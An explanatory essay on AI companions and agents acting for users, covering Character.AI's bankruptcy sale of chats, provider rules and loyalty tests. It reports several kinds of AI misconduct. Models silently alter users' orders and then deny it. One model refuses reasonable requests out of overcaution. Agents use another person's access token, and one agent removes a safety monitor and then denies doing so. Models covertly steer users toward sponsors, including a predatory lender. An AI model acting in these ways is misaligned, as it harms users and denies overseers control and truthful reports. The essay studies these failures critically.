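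The opening bid for the app was $10 million, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on a name, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). For more than a week, users could not find out who might soon own the record of their conversations.

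By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. The auction went ahead on December 1, and Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had offered. Neither sale is final, and the court will consider them on December 7 and 8.

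Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the buyer will receive no accounts or data from users under 18. Both points have some merit. Deleting everything would cut adults off from companions they may love, as the Replika update partly did. Excluding minors removes the most alarming part of the sale, but it protects only those the company can identify, and children often lie about their age online.

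An adult user's private chats would still go to a firm she didn't choose, and that firm could change the character she confided in. The company says the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but that commitment would protect users much more if the court wrote it into the order. Even if the bid covered only the accounts, it would come to less than two dollars for each American account, and many users would probably pay more than that to keep their chats from a stranger.

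### When a law firm or medical practice closes

Suppose Dana had told the same secrets to a lawyer who then retired and sold her practice. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.17, only other lawyers could buy it. The seller would have to notify Dana in writing of the sale and of her right to hire someone else or collect her file. If Dana did nothing for 90 days, her consent would be presumed. If nobody could reach her, the buyer could take over her case only with a court's permission. The buyer couldn't raise her fees to pay for the purchase, and would owe her the same secrecy as the seller did.

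Patients have less say. American privacy law lets a doctor transfer records to a buyer without asking each patient, as long as the same privacy rules will bind the buyer. Professional ethics require doctors who close a practice to tell patients how to get their records. If a bankrupt hospital or clinic can't afford to store its records, the Bankruptcy Code requires it to publish a notice and try to contact the patients. After a year, it must destroy any unclaimed records.

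The Bankruptcy Code gives customers of other businesses some protection too. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, it can sell that information only if the court approves after appointing an ombudsman to review the privacy issues. Attorneys general point out in their complaint that Character.AI's policy said it did not sell personal information (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But many privacy policies also let a company pass on data when it sells the whole business, and a judge has to weigh users' privacy against what creditors are owed.

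The rule for selling a law practice treats a client's silence as consent, which is tolerable because the client's file can go only to another lawyer, who has professional duties. The buyer of a chatbot company may have none, so a user's silence should count as refusal. The seller could email all users, name the buyer and its owners, and ask whether they want their chats transferred, downloaded or deleted. Some users would miss the email and lose their companions, so the seller should keep the account of anyone who doesn't reply sealed for a year before deleting it, much as a bankrupt clinic keeps its records.

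### Supportive systems that serve other interests

Control can also shift towards someone else without a sale or any visible change. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a situation in which people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but serves goals that conflict with theirs. It lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the harms.

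Users may be unable to tell from a conversation whose interests a system serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that tells someone to stand up. The reminder helps her if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same words may exploit her if their main purpose is to get her to meet an insurer's requirements.

Most of the evidence concerns advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 2026. It says that it keeps them separate from the answers and that they don't influence what the model recommends. Researchers have tested what could happen if a company mixed ads into the answers.

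In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

| How the study promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting them |
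|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting with the model made little difference to how often people chose sponsored options until the researchers told it to persuade them, and then the rate more than doubled. When sponsored options were labeled, the rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance, so disclosure may not solve the problem.

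The harm in this experiment was slight, however. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. People may care much less about being steered towards a particular novel than towards an expensive loan.

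In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models would act against a customer's interests for a sponsor. They told 23 models to act as a travel company's booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

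Some models even recommended sponsored services that were likely to harm the customer. GPT-5.1, for example, recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of relevant trials. Newer models have since been released and might resist sponsors better or persuade customers more skilfully.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and found that one short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users will only try this if they suspect a problem. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that people can discount a product mention they notice, but not a gradual change in how an assistant frames their choices.

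Users may notice even less when an agent acts for them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) studied people who helped build AI agents to represent their own preferences. Participants endorsed an agent's views as their own even when it had expressed them quite differently, and even though the developer's training had also shaped those views. If Dana had helped set up her shopping agent, she might defend its choice of airline as the one she would have picked.

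*Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that no rule or standard method makes developers disclose conflicts of interest. An agent that books travel may have access to a user's card details, her calendar and information about how much she is willing to pay. The brief calls for companies that develop and deploy consumer agents to owe users a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and health care.

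### Testing whether an agent is loyal

A Stanford project has tried to make loyalty testable. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) notes that the ordinary consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok don't promise loyalty. He suggests that companies building agents on such models could promise specific behaviour by contract, such as telling the user about any commission. Outsiders could then check whether the agent does so.

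In April 2026 he ran 47 test requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses, through GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old. The model's instructions set out its duties and the user's limits, including approved shops and a maximum of $200 per purchase. Simple automated checks tested for particular behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying. A second AI model then judged each answer against a description of what a loyal agent should do.

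The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases. It also passed all 47 checks on confirmation, but that result overstates how well it did, because an answer that refused to do anything also passed. The check for conflicts of interest could be run on only three cases. The model passed all three, but that is far too few to show that it would generally resist a commission.

In all seven failures, the model refused a reasonable request. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that market valuations were outside its authorisation. It also wouldn't recommend a restaurant, because its approved shops were Apple and Amazon. The user had limited what the model could buy, and the model treated this as a limit on what it could discuss. An agent this cautious won't spend anyone's money improperly, but people would soon stop using it or widen its permissions to get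 an answer.

Greenwood's results look much better than Wu and colleagues', but Greenwood instructed his model to be loyal to the user, while Wu and colleagues gave theirs a hint to favour the sponsor. Both sets of models tended to follow the operator's instructions, though some, such as Claude Opus 4.5, often put the user first anyway. A certificate of loyalty would therefore mean little if the operator could rewrite the instructions the next day.

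### Dividing control so that a grant of power is safe

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar danger. An American investment adviser who controls clients' money must generally keep it with a qualified custodian, such as a bank, which sends statements to the clients. Bernard Madoff's firm acted as its own custodian, so it could send clients statements of trades that had never happened. A company has at least as much opportunity to hide things as Madoff's firm did if it runs an AI agent, stores the agent's permissions, keeps the only record of what the agent did and earns money from the agent's choices.

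Dana could give her assistant power more safely if other people controlled some of these functions:

| Function | Who should control it | What it would change for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing limits | Her bank for payments, her phone for messages | The bank asks her before the assistant can renew its subscription |
| Keeping the record | A service that she can read and the provider can't edit | She sees the message to her sister the same evening |
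| Choosing between products | A company that takes no money from sellers | Nobody gains if she buys the dearer flight |
| Approving a new model or owner | Dana | Her permissions stop until she renews them |
| Testing | Outsiders who can see the operator's instructions and repeat the tests after each update | She learns if an update has made the assistant favour a sponsor |

Limits that the bank enforces are probably the most useful, because they work even if the assistant misunderstands Dana or its provider is dishonest. They are also easy to set up, since many banks already let customers cap spending on a card. But a bank can't tell whether a $180 flight was the best one available. Within those limits, Dana would still depend on the company that shapes the assistant's judgement, so she also needs that company to have no stake in which flight the assistant chooses.

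A safety update shouldn't have to wait for millions of people to approve it, so under this arrangement the provider could still change the model immediately. The assistant could keep talking to Dana after a change, but it couldn't spend money or send messages for her until she restored those permissions. She would find this irritating if it happened every week, so minor fixes could be exempt, provided that someone other than the provider decided what counts as minor.

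Services that are separate on paper may also have the same owner. A large technology company can own the phone, the payment system, the shop and the assistant, and its promise to keep them apart is only as reliable as the outside checks on it. Dana can keep two roles separate without anyone's help by using one system for companionship and another for errands.

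## How providers train models to handle reliance and permission

A bank can cap what Dana's assistant spends, but below the cap the assistant's behaviour depends largely on how the provider trained the model. Some AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Two of the best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

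### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first and means more than obeying an instruction's literal words.

A model that looks past a user's words might decide for itself what she "really" wants. OpenAI addresses this danger in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). GPT may consider how a user would feel on reflection, for example about sending an angry email, and raise the point with her. But it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" she has already made. Even if the assistant correctly predicted that Dana would want to cancel her sister's visit,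 it would still have to ask.

Some actions also need explicit and specific permission, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the Model Spec's August and October editions. These include actions whose side effects burden the user well beyond what her request implies, or affect other people more than social norms allow. Cancelling a family visit would probably need such permission because of its effect on other people.

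The same comparison gives an example in which a user's instruction conflicts with her longer-term interest. She has asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse, and now she asks for a lava cake. GPT would break the rules if it simply ordered the cake, because that ignores her earlier request. It would also break them if it flatly refused, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. It should ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait a little, and leave the final decision to her.

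On emotional dependence, OpenAI wants GPT to encourage users' relationships with other people, as far as this fits the users' goals, and not to replace those relationships. GPT should also help people understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user has said she wants to learn a skill, GPT can briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose whether to do the task together or hand it over, but it shouldn't give her an unwanted lecture when she asks for help.

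A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had published rules on permission that fit Dana's case closely. Before a complex task, the model and the user had to agree on which goals it could pursue, how much time or money it could spend, and when it had to stop and ask. Someone who asked for a business trip to London, for instance, would first see a proposed budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. Every agreement had to expire, and the model couldn't go beyond it even if that seemed best for the user. OpenAI also warned against asking about trivial steps, because users might start approving everything out of habit.

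Under those rules, the model could advise a user about a difficult situation with a peer but could never message the peer on its own initiative. It couldn't pursue revenue for OpenAI either. In one example, a model breaks the rules by pushing the paid plan on a user on the free plan who says money is tight and asks about upgrading. Dana's assistant would therefore have broken the rules by cancelling the visit, renewing its subscription and paying the debt. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition similar in practice to the previous one.

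OpenAI may have weakened these protections by moving the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, where nobody can override it, to "user" level. Mowshowitz regrets the change. A user might sensibly waive the rule for herself, but in the 2025 edition developers could also explicitly override user-level rules. If they still can, a company that builds a companion app on GPT could switch off a default that protects Dana's sister.

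### What a long history lets GPT infer

GPT may use memories of past conversations to work out what a user means. It should remember her preferences and corrections so that she doesn't have to repeat them, and distinguish what she said from what it inferred. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide to the new rules, GPT shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A user's pregnancy may be relevant in a private answer, but GPT mustn't reveal it in an email it drafts to her colleagues.

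GPT can therefore infer more in a longer relationship, because the history contains more evidence. In the 2025 edition, a user's history could relax the weakest rules, called guidelines, without an explicit request. Its example was a ban on swearing, which a request to talk like a pirate would lift. These rules let history change how GPT interprets a request or phrases an answer, but they don't let GPT treat something the user once confided as a new instruction.

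Unlike length, warmth alone is weak evidence of what someone wants done. If Dana tells the assistant that it understands her better than her sister does, she hasn't said whether her sister should come on Saturday. GPT also isn't supposed to take her side by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume she wants this based on what it thinks she'd like to hear.

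An assistant can still read into a request something the user didn't ask for. Suppose Dana has complained for months that her sister's visits exhaust her, and then types, "Sort out my weekend." The assistant might reasonably think this includes cancelling the visit. The rule on side effects should make it ask first, but OpenAI's examples give it limited practice with cases like this. In one, an agent that normally pays bills automatically must check with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed. That case is fairly easy, because changed details suggest fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

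### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis Claude's constitution puts on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals behind them. It also asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term well-being without being paternalistic. If a user wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, Claude can express concern but should generally respect her choice.

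Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who just wants working code would probably endorse having Claude write it, but one who has said he wants to improve might not. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

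This test is harder to apply than OpenAI's lava cake example, because Claude has to estimate what a user would endorse on reflection, and the user may be in no state to reflect. The answer affects how Claude supports the user but doesn't give it power over their affairs. When Claude works on someone's behalf, Anthropic expects it to act like a conscientious professional, who stays within what the user has authorised and flags a mistaken plan but respects the user's decision. Anthropic also tells Claude that the best time to stop and ask is usually just before a potentially destructive action.

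A company that builds an app on Claude can give Claude a persona and restrict its topics, but Anthropic doesn't allow the company to turn Claude against users, for example by having it exploit their emotions. The maker of a companion app therefore couldn't legitimately instruct Claude to produce the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

### A companion app's rules

Character.AI has tried to manage reliance mainly by reminding users that its characters aren't real people. In December 2024 it announced a disclaimer in every chat saying this and telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction. Characters whose names included words such as "therapist" or "doctor" would also carry a warning not to rely on them for professional advice. Users would also get a notification after an hour. In November 2025 the company stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended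 chats.

Excluding minors was a substantial change, but a disclaimer doesn't affect how a character responds when an adult confides that she has stopped seeing her friends. "Treat everything as fiction" is also poor guidance for a system that can send messages, because a message to Dana's sister would be real.

### How well models handle emotional reliance

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure this gap more generally. It generated prompts to test 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and used other models to judge the answers. It found inconsistencies of up to 20%. GPT-4.1, for example, broke a rule about being rationally optimistic by making unrealistic guarantees.

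For emotional reliance, the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5. In October 2025 the company updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI also reported that its automated graders approved 97% of the updated model's answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations showing signs of emotional reliance, compared with 50% before the update.

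That is a large improvement, though OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the graders. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so even a small failure rate would affect many of them.

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, got a less encouraging result with a broader test. For *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite wrote 368 prompts based on how people describe their relationships with chatbots, and classified each answer by whether it reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All four models they tested, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

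Both tests can be right even when their results differ, because a warm reply to "I love our talks" may reinforce companionship without doing harm. Both used single replies or prepared conversations with models that companies have since replaced, so neither shows how a current model responds to someone after eight months of use.

### Models that override their users

AlShikh (2026) tested whether models do what a user asks or quietly do something else in *I Know Better Than You*. He gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work orders, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. Models could suggest changes if they kept them separate from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The 13 non-Claude models averaged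 5.8%.

| Type of work | Silent overrides, two Claude models | Silent overrides, 13 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, in about three-quarters of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In a fifth of them, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

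AlShikh co-founded Writer, which competes with Anthropic in selling AI to businesses. Other researchers might also classify some of the edits differently. But the gap is very large, and the behaviour conflicts with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should not pass off a watered-down result as what the user asked for. The test can't establish whether Anthropic's emphasis on judgement over rules is to blame, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

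The same kind of change would matter more in a message that an agent sends without showing it to the user first.

Models also fail by not asking for clarification. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The models gave substantive answers when they should have clarified, refused or deferred in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. An instruction to seek clarification helped only GPT-4.1-mini. These were older models answering in text, so the rates may not apply to current agents, but the study suggests that a provider can't fix the problem just by adding "ask if unsure" to the instructions.

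Agents have also taken steps that nobody authorised. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking, and that in one test it used an access token it had identified as someone else's. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Companies don't always report how many tasks went normally, so these incidents don't show how often agents overstep.

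### The dispute over warmth

OpenAI and Anthropic both want models that support people and also encourage them to turn to others. The case for this is that someone who is lonely or ashamed may talk to a chatbot before talking to anyone else. A kind reply can make the next conversation easier, but the person might end the exchange if the reply is cold.

Redirecting people can also go wrong. Someone who mentions a sad day and gets a list of helplines may feel handed off. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* accepts the concern behind Anthropic's intervention in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but calls the intervention unnecessary for that model and likely to do substantial harm.

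Others would make chatbots less like people. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person", and should avoid designs that suggest the system has feelings or suffers. His main worry was that users would come to believe AI was conscious. Training models to be warmer can also make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did this with five models, and error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

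This is a strong objection to the careless way companies might train for warmth, since sad users often need accurate advice most. It doesn't show that warmth always reduces accuracy, because a company can train for both. A plainer style wouldn't remove reliance, since personal topics increased it more than warmth did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

A third group thinks adults should decide for themselves. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wants that, but not in order to increase usage. The new Model Spec fits this view, because OpenAI removed most of its style guidance, including an instruction to be warm, and now leaves style largely to users. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also removed an instruction to "love humanity", which he doesn't consider a matter of style.

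Respect for adults' choices seems a good reason to let Dana have an affectionate companion, even if other people think she depends on it too much. It is a weaker reason to let a company decide how affectionate the companion becomes, or train it on whatever keeps her talking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that does them no good, but users have little means of checking this.

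### Declining total control

A user may also offer the assistant far more power than it should take. Suppose Dana writes at midnight, "I'm so tired of deciding things. You know me better than anyone. Take over my money and my messages, and don't ask me again."

The assistant could answer, "That sounds exhausting, and I can take on some of it. I don't want to run all of it, because I'd get things wrong that matter to you. Is it the bills that are wearing you down? I could pay the regular ones up to $100 each for the next month and show you a list every Sunday. I'd still check with you before touching your savings or writing to your family. You could look at this tomorrow, and if it seems right, we'll set it up. Does your sister know how tired you are?"

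This reply declines general permission but offers to accept a specific one, with a spending limit, an end date and a record Dana can inspect. It also leaves the decision until she has slept, and mentions her sister once without insisting that Dana call.

Dana is free to hand over everything if she wants to. The assistant is only asking which decisions she wants to hand over, and she can widen the permission once she has seen how the first month goes.

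The assistant should also be open about what it won't do. The forum writer hadad argues in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026) that an AI that declines a task should stop and say so, and should almost never act against its user, for example by locking her out of her own system. If Dana insists on giving it everything, the assistant can repeat what it is willing to take on. It shouldn't pretend to accept and then ignore half of her instructions, or freeze her card to protect her from her own choices.
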